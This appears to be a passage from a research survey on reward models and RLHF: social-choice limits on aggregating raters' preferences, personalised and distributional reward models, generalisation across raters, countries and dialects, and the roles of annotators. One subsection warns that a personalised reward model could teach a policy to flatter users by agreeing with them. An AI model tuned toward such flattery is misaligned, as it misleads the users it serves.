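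Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this model of choice to work out how much benefit a method can lose. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest average benefit that any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit that the method achieves, in the worst case. When each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

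```
(s/2) · (1 + e^-s) / (1 - e^-s)
```

At s = 5 this bound is about 2.5, so even unlimited data may yield only 40% of the possible benefit. The worst case resembles the example above: a small minority cares a great deal about one answer, a large majority is mildly against it, and the two groups balance so that raters split evenly on every pair. Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit for the ordinary pooled score that is the square of this bound, or 6.4 at s = 5.

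With a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, the distortion of ordinary training can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues give an example with two unpopular answers that raters mostly compared with a popular third, so the data contain little evidence about which of the two is better. The original model almost never writes the popular answer, and the penalty stops the policy from moving to it, so the policy has to choose between the two unpopular answers, whose order is least reliable. The example requires raters to compare a very different mix of answers from the one the original model writes, and how bad the loss can be when the two mixes match remains an open question in their work. All these bounds describe constructed worst cases, not estimates of what any actual chatbot loses.

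Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't use a single score, achieves the best possible bound with or without the penalty. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends the voting rule behind this method. The rule can also handle cycles, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, by varying its answer at random. No set of scores can represent a cycle. But in the first example a beats both rivals, so Nash learning would give a every time, and 45% of people would always get the answer they like least.

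Another option is to ask each person for more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that one comparison per person isn't enough to work out the mixture of preferences in a population, but two are enough under fairly mild conditions. Projects often have several comparisons from each person but lose track of who made which when they pool the data. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, each ranked many sets of answers.

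### When raters agree and lose

The Borda result lets every answer have its own score. A real reward model computes scores from features that many answers share, and this creates a further problem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, like those from the added layer described earlier. They test two requirements:

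- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, training produces it.

The Borda count meets the first and fails the second. Ge and colleagues prove that with shared features, the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses can fail both. The same weights apply to every comparison, so weights that suit the most influential pairs can reverse a pair that all raters ordered the same way. The proof constructs such a case but does not show how common these cases are. It also assumes fixed features, although Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the failure to richer kinds of model.

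Ge and colleagues found a rule that meets both requirements, based on counting how many rivals each answer beats by majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that breaks the two requirements less often than the Bradley-Terry loss on synthetic and real data. The case for this algorithm would be stronger if someone showed that people prefer the answers of a policy trained with it.

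Routine choices about how to collect and clean labels can also change the voting rule. Developers often collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces the Borda count with a ranking by the number of majority wins. In the first example, a beats both rivals and b beats only c, so this step makes a the winner. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that training also respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair.

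*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that developers should make these choices deliberately, using social choice theory to help decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. The theorems support making the choice openly, but they don't settle which rule is fair, because that depends on whether one cares more about majorities, average benefit or the people who do worst.

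### Keeping disagreement in the score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, it outputs an average μ and a spread σ:

```
P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (μ(A) - μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )
```

Φ uses the normal curve to convert a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability. An answer that wins about half the time, whether the other answer is good or bad, gets a wide spread of possible scores. A second version assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list.

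The researchers tested both on a mixture of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labels showing which was which. They measured the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves could explain. In the simpler version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture, which indicates that the model had detected the conflict between the two.

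The researchers then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. For the second distributional version, the researchers replaced each answer's average score with a pessimistic one, the value at the bottom 1% of its distribution. This version scored the harmful answer higher for 13.4% of the prompts, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

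This gain came from the pessimism, since the same model's average scores were higher for the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model's were. The conflict was also unusually simple, with about half the data following one instruction and half following another. Differences between people are messier, and a wide spread could mean that raters hold different values or that some of them weren't paying attention. A distribution learned only from the 60–40 choices between A and B can't show how badly A hurts the minority.

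Another approach is to make the gap between two scores reflect how far people agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a Llama 3 model judge each training pair ten times, and turned the votes into a margin m. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, 7–3 gives 0.4 and 5–5 gives 0. The loss becomes

```
loss = -ln( 1 / (1 + e^-(r(chosen) - r(rejected) - m)) )
```

The margin pushes the scores further apart when the votes are unanimous and has no effect when they split, so contested pairs end up relatively close to a tie. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimated preferences rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On two datasets the model had not trained on, it rose from 0.377 to 0.488. It hardly changed for prompts with one correct answer.

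The test was small, with 150 pairs and three annotators. The annotators estimated how ten people would divide instead of giving their own preferences, so the target was itself a guess. Ten samples from one language model also may not disagree in the ways that people do, since Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers cluster in one part of the range of human values. Several human judgments per pair would be a sounder basis for the margin, and Padmakumar and colleagues used a model only because of the cost of collecting them.

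### A separate score for each person

A developer can also avoid pooling and fit a score to each user. Nobody makes enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so most of the model has to be common to everyone. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, combine two shared scoring functions:

```
score for user u = w(u,1) · φ1(prompt, answer) + w(u,2) · φ2(prompt, answer)
```

Training on data from many people produces the two functions φ1 and φ2 and starting weights that a few comparisons can adjust effectively. A new user's comparisons then change only that user's weights. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, use a similar design and add a large pool of answers that nobody has judged. They use their model to predict which of these answers a given user would like, then train it on the confident predictions as well.

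The table gives pairwise accuracy for new users, whose comparisons played no part in training the shared functions.

| Data | Source | Supplied by each new user | One pooled model | Best personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | About 3 conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Reddit summaries | Cai and colleagues | 50 comparisons | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Reddit summaries | Xu and colleagues | 50 comparisons | 64.3% | 70.1% |
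| Chatbot Arena votes | Xu and colleagues | 12 comparisons | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| HelpSteer2, simulated users | Xu and colleagues | 10 comparisons | 63.2% | 71.2% |
| PersonalLLM, simulated users | Xu and colleagues | 9 comparisons | 89.0% | 95.5% |

For real people, the likely gain is about one to three percentage points. A weak pooled model probably explains part of the larger gain on Reddit summaries. Xu and colleagues' pooled model scored 3.5 points lower than Cai and colleagues' under the same protocol, and its score varied a good deal between runs. The best personal models in the two studies both scored about 70%. The Chatbot Arena result comes from only 19 new users, and its uncertainty is about as large as the gain.

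The two biggest gains apart from that one involve simulated users. In PersonalLLM, each "user" is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, which is very close to the form the personal models assume. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its own method on PersonalLLM and two other widely used benchmarks that also construct their users' preferences. High scores on such tests show that a method can recover the kind of differences the designers built in, but they are much weaker evidence that real people differ in that way.

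Personal differences should show up in PRISM, where real people talked about values and controversies. Cai and colleagues tried six earlier personalized methods and variants on it, but only one beat the pooled model for new users, by 0.3 points. More comparisons might help, but there is little sign of a large gain. When Xu and colleagues increased the number from 10 to 50 for simulated HelpSteer2 users, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 66.0%. Some of the remaining error may be impossible for any model to remove, because people do not always repeat their own choices.

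A small average gain could still hide a large benefit for people with unusual tastes. Cai and colleagues looked at the tenth of new PRISM users whom one version of their model predicted worst, and it was right only 37.9% of the time, well below chance. Picking out the worst tenth afterwards guarantees a low figure, so this doesn't show that the model had their preferences backwards. If the model had the same 65% chance of being right for every user, and each user had 15 test pairs, the unluckiest tenth would average about 43%. A second batch of comparisons from the same people would show how much of the shortfall is real.

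It is also unclear how much these models use what they learn about a particular person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports an experiment on personalised explanations of recommendations, in which each user received another user's fitted settings. For every trained method, the swap changed the selected text's word overlap with a reference text by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Word overlap is a crude measure and may miss differences a reader would notice. But the swap is a good test and would be easy to repeat on PRISM. If accuracy stayed at 65.2% with other users' weights, the gain would have come from a better shared model.

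#### Should a model learn what each user likes to hear?

Even a personal model that predicts its user's choices perfectly could be harmful. If someone keeps choosing answers that agree with them, their model will score agreement highly, and a policy trained on those scores will agree with them more. Pairwise accuracy can't reveal the problem, because a model that has learned that a user prefers flattery predicts that user's choices better.

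The usual reply is to personalise only some features, as Movva and colleagues did with prose, and keep one standard for accuracy and safety. This is harder with the two functions that Cai and colleagues learn from data, because they may not separate style from substance. A user's weight on φ2 might increase both brevity and agreement. The developer would have to check what each function rewards before letting users' choices adjust its weight.

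#### Disagreement that is not about values

The voting analysis assumes that raters want different things. Some disagreement has other causes, and a fairer vote is the wrong remedy for it. In 26 of the 150 pairs in Padmakumar and colleagues' test set, the two answers were paraphrases of each other, so raters who split on those pairs probably did so because neither answer was clearly better. Siththaranjan and colleagues include such cases in what they call *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model. Hidden context includes a rater's values and also how the rater interprets the word "helpful".

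Random careless errors average out in a large enough pool, but they can distort the alternatives to pooling more. A distributional model may give an answer a wide spread of scores because raters were tired, and a personal model may register a few slips as an unusual taste. When raters disagree about a fact, such as who is president of South Africa, the developer should look it up, because neither a majority nor a compromise makes an answer true.

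Raters may disagree because they read the instructions differently or because they hold different values. To find out which, a developer could clarify the instructions and ask raters to judge the answers again. Clearer instructions should reduce disagreement over what "helpful" means, but not disagreement over religion. Measuring the change requires several people to judge the same answers. The Community Alignment dataset includes more than 2,500 sets of answers that were each judged by at least ten annotators.

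## How well the score predicts people who were not raters

Most people who use a chatbot made none of the comparisons behind it. The score predicts their preferences only if they would have chosen much as the raters did. The most often cited evidence that they would comes from InstructGPT.

### InstructGPT's two tests

Ouyang and colleagues divided their roughly 40 contractors into five groups that had produced similar amounts of data. They trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of held-out raters, so their advantage over guessing was about seven eighths as large for new raters. An appendix appears to swap the two labels, which would mean that the models predicted held-out raters better than the raters they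 had trained on, but the main text is almost certainly right.

For the second test, OpenAI hired people who had produced no training data to compare the finished models' answers. These people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did.

Both tests used people similar to the raters whose comparisons trained the model. The contractors in the five groups had all passed the same screening, in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with its researchers' own and looked for roughly 75% agreement, so it partly selected people who judged alike. The second set of raters skipped the screening but came from the same vendors. The original contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters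 were under 35 and none was 65 or older.

The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy. The original raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and people with very different tastes could all prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often doesn't. The result is good evidence that the training taught something that people who were not raters also want, but it is much weaker evidence about choices between two competent answers.

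### How accurate could a reward model be?

The reward model's accuracy of 72.4% is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, 72.6%. Disagreement between raters limits how accurate even a perfect reward model could be, because no single score can predict both sides.

Take a pair of answers, and let m be the share of raters who would choose the more popular one. A predictor that doesn't know who is choosing does best by always naming the popular answer, and it is then right with probability m. Two raters agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one:

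```
best accuracy = m
agreement     = m² + (1 - m)²
```

If every pair is equally hard, m is the same throughout. Setting the agreement to 0.726 and solving for m gives

```
m = (1 + √(2 × 0.726 - 1)) / 2 = 0.836
```

so the best possible accuracy is about 84%. Now suppose that raters are unanimous on a share c of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. The agreement rate is c + (1 − c)/2, and so is the best possible accuracy. The ceiling is then the agreement rate itself, about 73%, with raters unanimous on 45% of pairs and flipping coins on 55%.

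Every other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling between these two. The ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate because m² + (1 − m)² is never greater than m when m is at least one half. It can't be higher than 84% because the agreement curve bends upwards, so making some pairs easier and others harder while keeping the same average m raises agreement. Equal difficulty therefore gives the highest accuracy for any given agreement rate.

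Real pairs surely range from obvious choices to pairs that split raters evenly, so InstructGPT's reward model probably could have gained a few points even on its own raters. Its 69.6% accuracy on held-out groups of raters is three points below the lowest possible ceiling, if the agreement rate came from similar pairs. That rate has a margin of error of 1.5 points.

The unscreened raters agreed with each other more often than the screened raters did, 77.3% of the time, which puts their ceiling between 77% and 87%. Screening evidently did not select unusually like-minded people, although the two groups may have judged different pairs. The ceiling applies only to a model that uses the same scores for everyone. A personalised model could exceed it if raters disagree because of stable differences in taste, but such models have so far gained only one to three points for real people.

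### Raters in other countries

PRISM's international participants allow a harder test. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) measured how well an existing OpenAssistant reward model predicted PRISM participants' choices in seven countries. They then tuned a separate copy for each country on 85% of that country's participants and tested it on the rest.

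| Country | Existing model | Tuned on others from the same country |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% |

The existing model did little better than chance in Mexico, and tuning helped in every country except South Africa. But PRISM's national groups are small, so the figures for single countries are noisy. The average gain of 3.6 points may also have little to do with nationality. PRISM's answers are short and often about controversies, and any PRISM data would have helped the model adapt to them. Tuning each copy on participants from a different country would show how much of the gain is cultural. In the personalisation studies, one pooled model reached 64.2% on new PRISM participants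 without information about where they lived, though the model and the data split were both different.

Oh and colleagues also tried to isolate what was distinctive about each country's preferences by training only on the pairs where the existing model disagreed with the participant. The resulting models predicted 63.0% of the new participants' choices that the existing model had got wrong, compared with 27.4% after ordinary tuning on a country's full data. But they averaged only 46.9% on all choices, which is worse than guessing. Since every training example contradicted the existing model, the new models may mostly have learned to reverse its rankings. That would raise the first figure and lower the second whether or not people in a country share distinctive preferences. The best version of the full method, which also gives less weight to choices the existing model disagrees with more strongly,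 averaged 63.4% on all choices.

### Who takes part changes which model wins

Developers can also use ratings to choose between finished models, where the effect of choosing different raters is easier to see. Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models using all participants' ratings, then again using ratings from one region at a time. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the United States. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa.

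Some of this may be noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Differences in what people talked about may also explain some of it. The model Zephyr did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. The researchers balanced the types of conversation to reduce this problem. They also found clusters of people who had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, and whose ratings still differed.

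Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels to see who gains and who loses. For each panel, they picked the model its members rated highest on average, then measured how well that model suited other people. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample meant to represent the US or UK population. Others contained 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the US data, panels of men picked models that suited the whole sample less well than those picked by representative panels of the same size. Panels of white people appeared to pick models that suited the whole sample better than representative panels' choices did, while leaving non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore prefer the all-white panel.

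When participants in the US sample saw answers from up to four models, the most popular model was their top choice at most 45% of the time. Random choice would give about 25%, so participants shared a good deal of taste, but no model came close to being everyone's first choice. Those who preferred another answer did not necessarily dislike the most popular model's answer.

### Training on one group's feedback

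If groups judge differently, models trained on each group's feedback should also behave differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the researchers used a model without safety training to generate the answers so that some would be objectionable.

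Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher on the same measure than liberals did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression and most likely describe the odds of a higher rating, so they sound larger than the differences in the ratings themselves.

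The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using equal amounts of feedback from each of the two groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' feedback, and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' feedback was similar. Models trained on women's feedback scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's.

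These effects are real but modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 24 points compared with the untrained models, about seven times the difference between training on women's and men's feedback. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for the toxicity ratings in every group.

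The experiment doesn't show whose feedback produced the better model. GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but it applies one standard to all the models, so a group whose ratings are closer to that standard will appear to have trained a better model. Conservatives and Black participants rated emotional awareness more generously to begin with, so their ratings put less pressure on the models to change. Having members of each group judge both models' answers would test whether people are better served by their own group's feedback.

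How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than which group gave the feedback. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, using the average rating for each answer lowered it by 22.9, and keeping only the majority rating lowered it by 15.8. The larger number of labels can't fully explain why keeping every rating worked better than majority voting, because averaging also leaves only one label per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating.

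### Political opinions

Even without access to the raters, a developer can test whose opinions a reward model favours. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three open reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was strongest on topics such as climate change and renewable energy, but on taxation the models favoured the right-leaning statements.

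A second experiment makes it doubtful that the raters' politics caused this lean. Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using collections of everyday and scientific facts instead of preference comparisons, and removed the few political examples they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Differences in wording between true and false statements seemed to explain the lean on only one of the four datasets. Some of the lean may come from the starting model, as it does with agency and communion. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively, which would affect every result.

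*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with people's answers to questions from US public opinion surveys and PRISM. For each question, Elle used the models to score every possible answer and converted the scores into shares with the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two answers. Elle then measured how closely these shares matched those of the respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1. For PRISM participants as a whole, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the reward model. The match depended more on the model than on the group of people it was compared with. But the order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the US surveys. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

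That result fits poorly with the left-leaning scores, since both studies tested UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model. The measure may partly explain the discrepancy. If a reward model gives the possible answers similar scores, the formula gives them nearly equal shares, which will look like a good match for any group whose answers are spread widely. A high match can therefore mean only that the reward model scores the answers about the same, so it isn't good evidence that the model would favour answers the group likes.

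Overall scores can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models on social stereotypes and found that leading models favoured the anti-stereotypical sentence for race and religion but the stereotypical one for gender and profession. These biases nearly cancelled out, so the models looked neutral overall.

### Dialect

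A reward model can prefer the worse answer because of how a person writes, whatever their opinions. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used fixed rules to translate the prompt and both answers in 1,843 test cases from RewardBench. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One reward model correctly preferred a refusal in the original version, but preferred an answer giving out a PIN in the translated one.

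All 17 models were less accurate on the translated cases, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Every model also tended to give an answer a higher score in the mainstream variety than in translation, often by a wide margin.

The translations may have caused part of this, since speakers who reviewed the pronunciation-based spellings rated them only moderately natural, 3.01 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of texts where people had written both versions, the preference mostly disappeared. Six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear difference. But those texts were posts and transcribed speech that the models scored without any prompt, so they don't represent a chatbot's answers well. The loss of accuracy is more worrying, because it concerns whether the model still scores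 the better answer higher when someone writes in their own dialect.

### Differences in taste and differences in values

People can differ from most raters in taste, such as by preferring prose to bullet points, or in values, such as by thinking an answer demeans women when most raters do not. A single score handles both kinds of difference badly, but a mistake about taste usually does little harm, and users can correct it by saying what they want.

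Reward models often fail to account for that correction. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models could rank answers to suit different users. They wrote four answers to each prompt in different styles and adapted the prompts to convey different preferences. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49.27% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Training on more varied raters may not fix this, because the prompt already contains the information the model needs.

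People also agree more about some qualities than others. Kirk and colleagues asked participants, before their conversations, to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Comparisons that depend on accuracy or clear writing are therefore more likely to predict what strangers prefer than comparisons about abortion or religion. PRISM sought out topics like abortion and religion, while InstructGPT's customers mostly asked for text generation, answers and ideas. This difference probably explains some of the gap between their accuracy figures.

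Men and women in the experiment by Ali and colleagues may have different ideas of what is harmful, or they may use the toxicity scale differently. These explanations are hard to tell apart in the data because the ratings look the same in both cases.

### Everyone whose judgement enters

Raters are only one of the groups whose judgement shapes a score. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT also reflected their own preferences, because they wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a clear answer, and they suspect this was partly because the instructions told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Different contractors following the same instructions might well have taught the model the same habit.

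Users' prompts determine which situations raters judge. OpenAI's customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set and all the prompts used in the policy's reinforcement learning. For most of the project these customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, so they were far from a cross-section of the public. Customers may also want things that the people using their products don't, such as a chatbot that keeps people on a company's site for as long as possible.

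People also differ in what they talk to models about. In PRISM, women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more often than younger people. Even a representative panel of raters can't express preferences about many of the things other people ask if it judges only prompts from a narrow set of users.

The people who choose the candidate answers have a similar influence, since models' answers in English cluster in an area that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model grades the answers, whoever writes its rubric or *constitution*, a list of principles for its behaviour, takes over much of the raters' role. A rubric derived from raters' comparisons still depends on who the raters were, as OpenAI's separate rubrics for general users and policy experts suggest.

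### What are the raters for?

Whether any of this calls for a more representative set of raters depends on why the developer asked for their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have.

In the first, *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. The designers can overrule any choice they disagree with, because the aim was to reproduce their view. In the second, *evidence*, raters tell the designers something they don't already know, either about the facts or about what a community believes. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational, but the decision remains theirs. In the third, *authority*, the raters' choice counts because of who the raters are. They act as a "mini-legislature" for the wider population, and the designers have a reason to follow their choice even when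 the designers think it is mistaken.

| Role | Whom to ask | How to check their judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, from varied backgrounds | See whether raters agree with each other |
| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a sample that mirrors the community | Expect disagreement, and record how people divide |
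| Authority | A random or representative sample of the population | Expect disagreement, and don't remove dissenters |

A representative sample of the public would be a mistake for extension, since it would bring in views that the designers don't hold. For evidence about facts, a panel's variety matters more than its proportions. If 1% of people can recognise a particular insult, a panel that mirrors the population may contain only one of them, and a developer who wants to catch the insult needs several. Proportions matter for evidence about public opinion, as they do in a poll. For authority, the raters' claim to decide rests entirely on fair selection, so a skilled but hand-picked panel would have none.

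The InstructGPT tests mean something different under each role. Under extension, the useful test is whether the reward model predicts the researchers' preferences, and it hardly matters whether it predicts those of strangers. If the raters are meant to be evidence about the public, the 69.6% figure is a start, but the test needs a sample of the public. Under authority, even perfect prediction would fall short, because the people whose votes were predicted would still not have voted.

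Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, along with the earlier work on summaries and story style, because its designers selected raters who agreed with them. Anthropic's early assistant comes under evidence because Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. Neither project fits its role perfectly. OpenAI asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise, which makes sense if raters are meant to supply knowledge the designers lack. Raters may not know their role either, because an instruction to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless doesn't specify whether to apply company policy, their own view or the view of most people.

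A company can also misdescribe the raters' role. If it says that the public or a panel of experts decided how its model behaves, but it chose raters who agreed with it and overruled the rest, responsibility for harm appears to shift to people who had little power. Coyne recommends deciding the raters' role separately for each quality. A developer might rely on its own staff for house style, doctors for medical accuracy and a representative panel for contested moral questions.

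Authority is the hardest of the three to achieve with comparisons, because designers pick the questions and decide how to combine the choices. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then keep their distance, and that a developer could do the same. But legislators know what they are voting on and can debate it first, while a rater who picks between two replies about grief can't know what rule a reward model will learn from the choice. Asking people to choose the principles directly avoids that problem.

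### Asking the public for principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The organisers turned the popular rules into a constitution, which overlapped by roughly half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and had similar results on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

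In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contested prompts, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drafted possible changes, then adopted some and rejected others.

These exercises reached people far outside the usual pool of contractors, and each changed a document that guides a widely used model. But the changes were small, and a thousand people can represent the most common opinions in a country much better than those of its small minorities, let alone the world's. Coyne thinks Collective Constitutional AI probably treats participants' views partly as evidence and partly as authoritative. OpenAI seems to have treated its survey responses more as evidence alone, since the company decided which disagreements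 to act on. To give the participants authority, it would have had to promise beforehand to adopt the result, including any parts it disliked.

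## How well the score works on new prompts, languages and tasks

Even raters whose judgement everyone accepts can assess only a tiny share of what people ask a chatbot. New requests may differ in wording, language or subject, or may require the model to operate a computer rather than write a reply. If the raters' standards stay the same across these changes, a reward model that has learned them should still rank answers as the raters would. If it has instead learned patterns particular to its dataset, it should get worse when those patterns no longer predict the raters' preferences.

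In an early encouraging result, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. They illustrated this with a few hand-picked prompts and didn't measure how often the model succeeded. The model sometimes replied in English to an instruction in another language.

### Other languages and harder problems

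In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested whether preference training in English also reduces toxic text in other languages. They used direct preference optimisation to train six multilingual models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models openings likely to draw out toxic text in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, the smallest model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The larger models probably improved less because the researchers updated under 2% of their parameters.

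Li and colleagues also looked inside the models for the reason and found neurons that respond to toxic openings in many languages and make toxic words in many languages more likely. The English training reduced these neurons' activity. Transfer was weakest for Hindi, Korean and Czech in mGPT, perhaps because the model represents those languages less like English. These findings fit the view that preference data mostly reweight what the starting model already has. If the model has one representation of an insult for all its languages, English examples are enough to change how it uses that representation.

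Toxicity is an unusually easy quality to transfer, and a single automatic classifier scored it here. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusals of malicious requests transferred poorly between languages, and preference training mostly in English made a model worse at answering questions in other languages.

Their experiment had no separate reward model, but *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) trained one in a single language and used it to improve a language model's answers in another. For summaries and open-ended dialogue, people preferred the new answers to those the model gave before this step. Sometimes this reward model even worked better than one trained in the target language. One possible explanation is that it can't have learned to reward common phrases in a language it wasn't trained on, so fewer surface cues can skew its scores.

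Developers also want judgements about easy cases to carry over to hard ones, because people can't reliably compare answers they can't check. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained on human labels for the easier problems in a set of competition mathematics could usefully rank solutions to the harder ones. Those labels marked the steps of a solution as right or wrong, so they recorded facts about mathematics more than preferences. The result is therefore weak evidence that people's choices between simple condolence messages would teach a model to judge difficult ones.

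### What reward models memorise

A reward model can predict a choice because it has learned a general rule or because it remembers that particular pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same model many times on different parts of the data. They took about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset they trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other five. The *counterfactual memorisation* of a pair is the difference between the two groups:

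```
average P(chosen over rejected), models trained on the pair
- average P(chosen over rejected), models not trained on it
```

Suppose the 20 models that saw a pair in training give the chosen answer a 90% chance on average. If the five models that didn't see it give that answer 85%, the memorisation is 0.05, and a general rule would have predicted the choice anyway. If those five give it 40%, the memorisation is 0.50, and the 20 models got the pair right only because they had seen it. Averages of 20% and 15% also differ by 0.05, but then both groups got the pair wrong, so Verhoeven and colleagues examined the two averages as well as the difference.

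Verhoeven and colleagues left out whole raters rather than single pairs, so a model could not learn a rater's habits from that rater's other choices. The five models were therefore tested on new prompts and new people at the same time. The researchers think this matters little, because memorisation varied much more among one rater's pairs than between raters.

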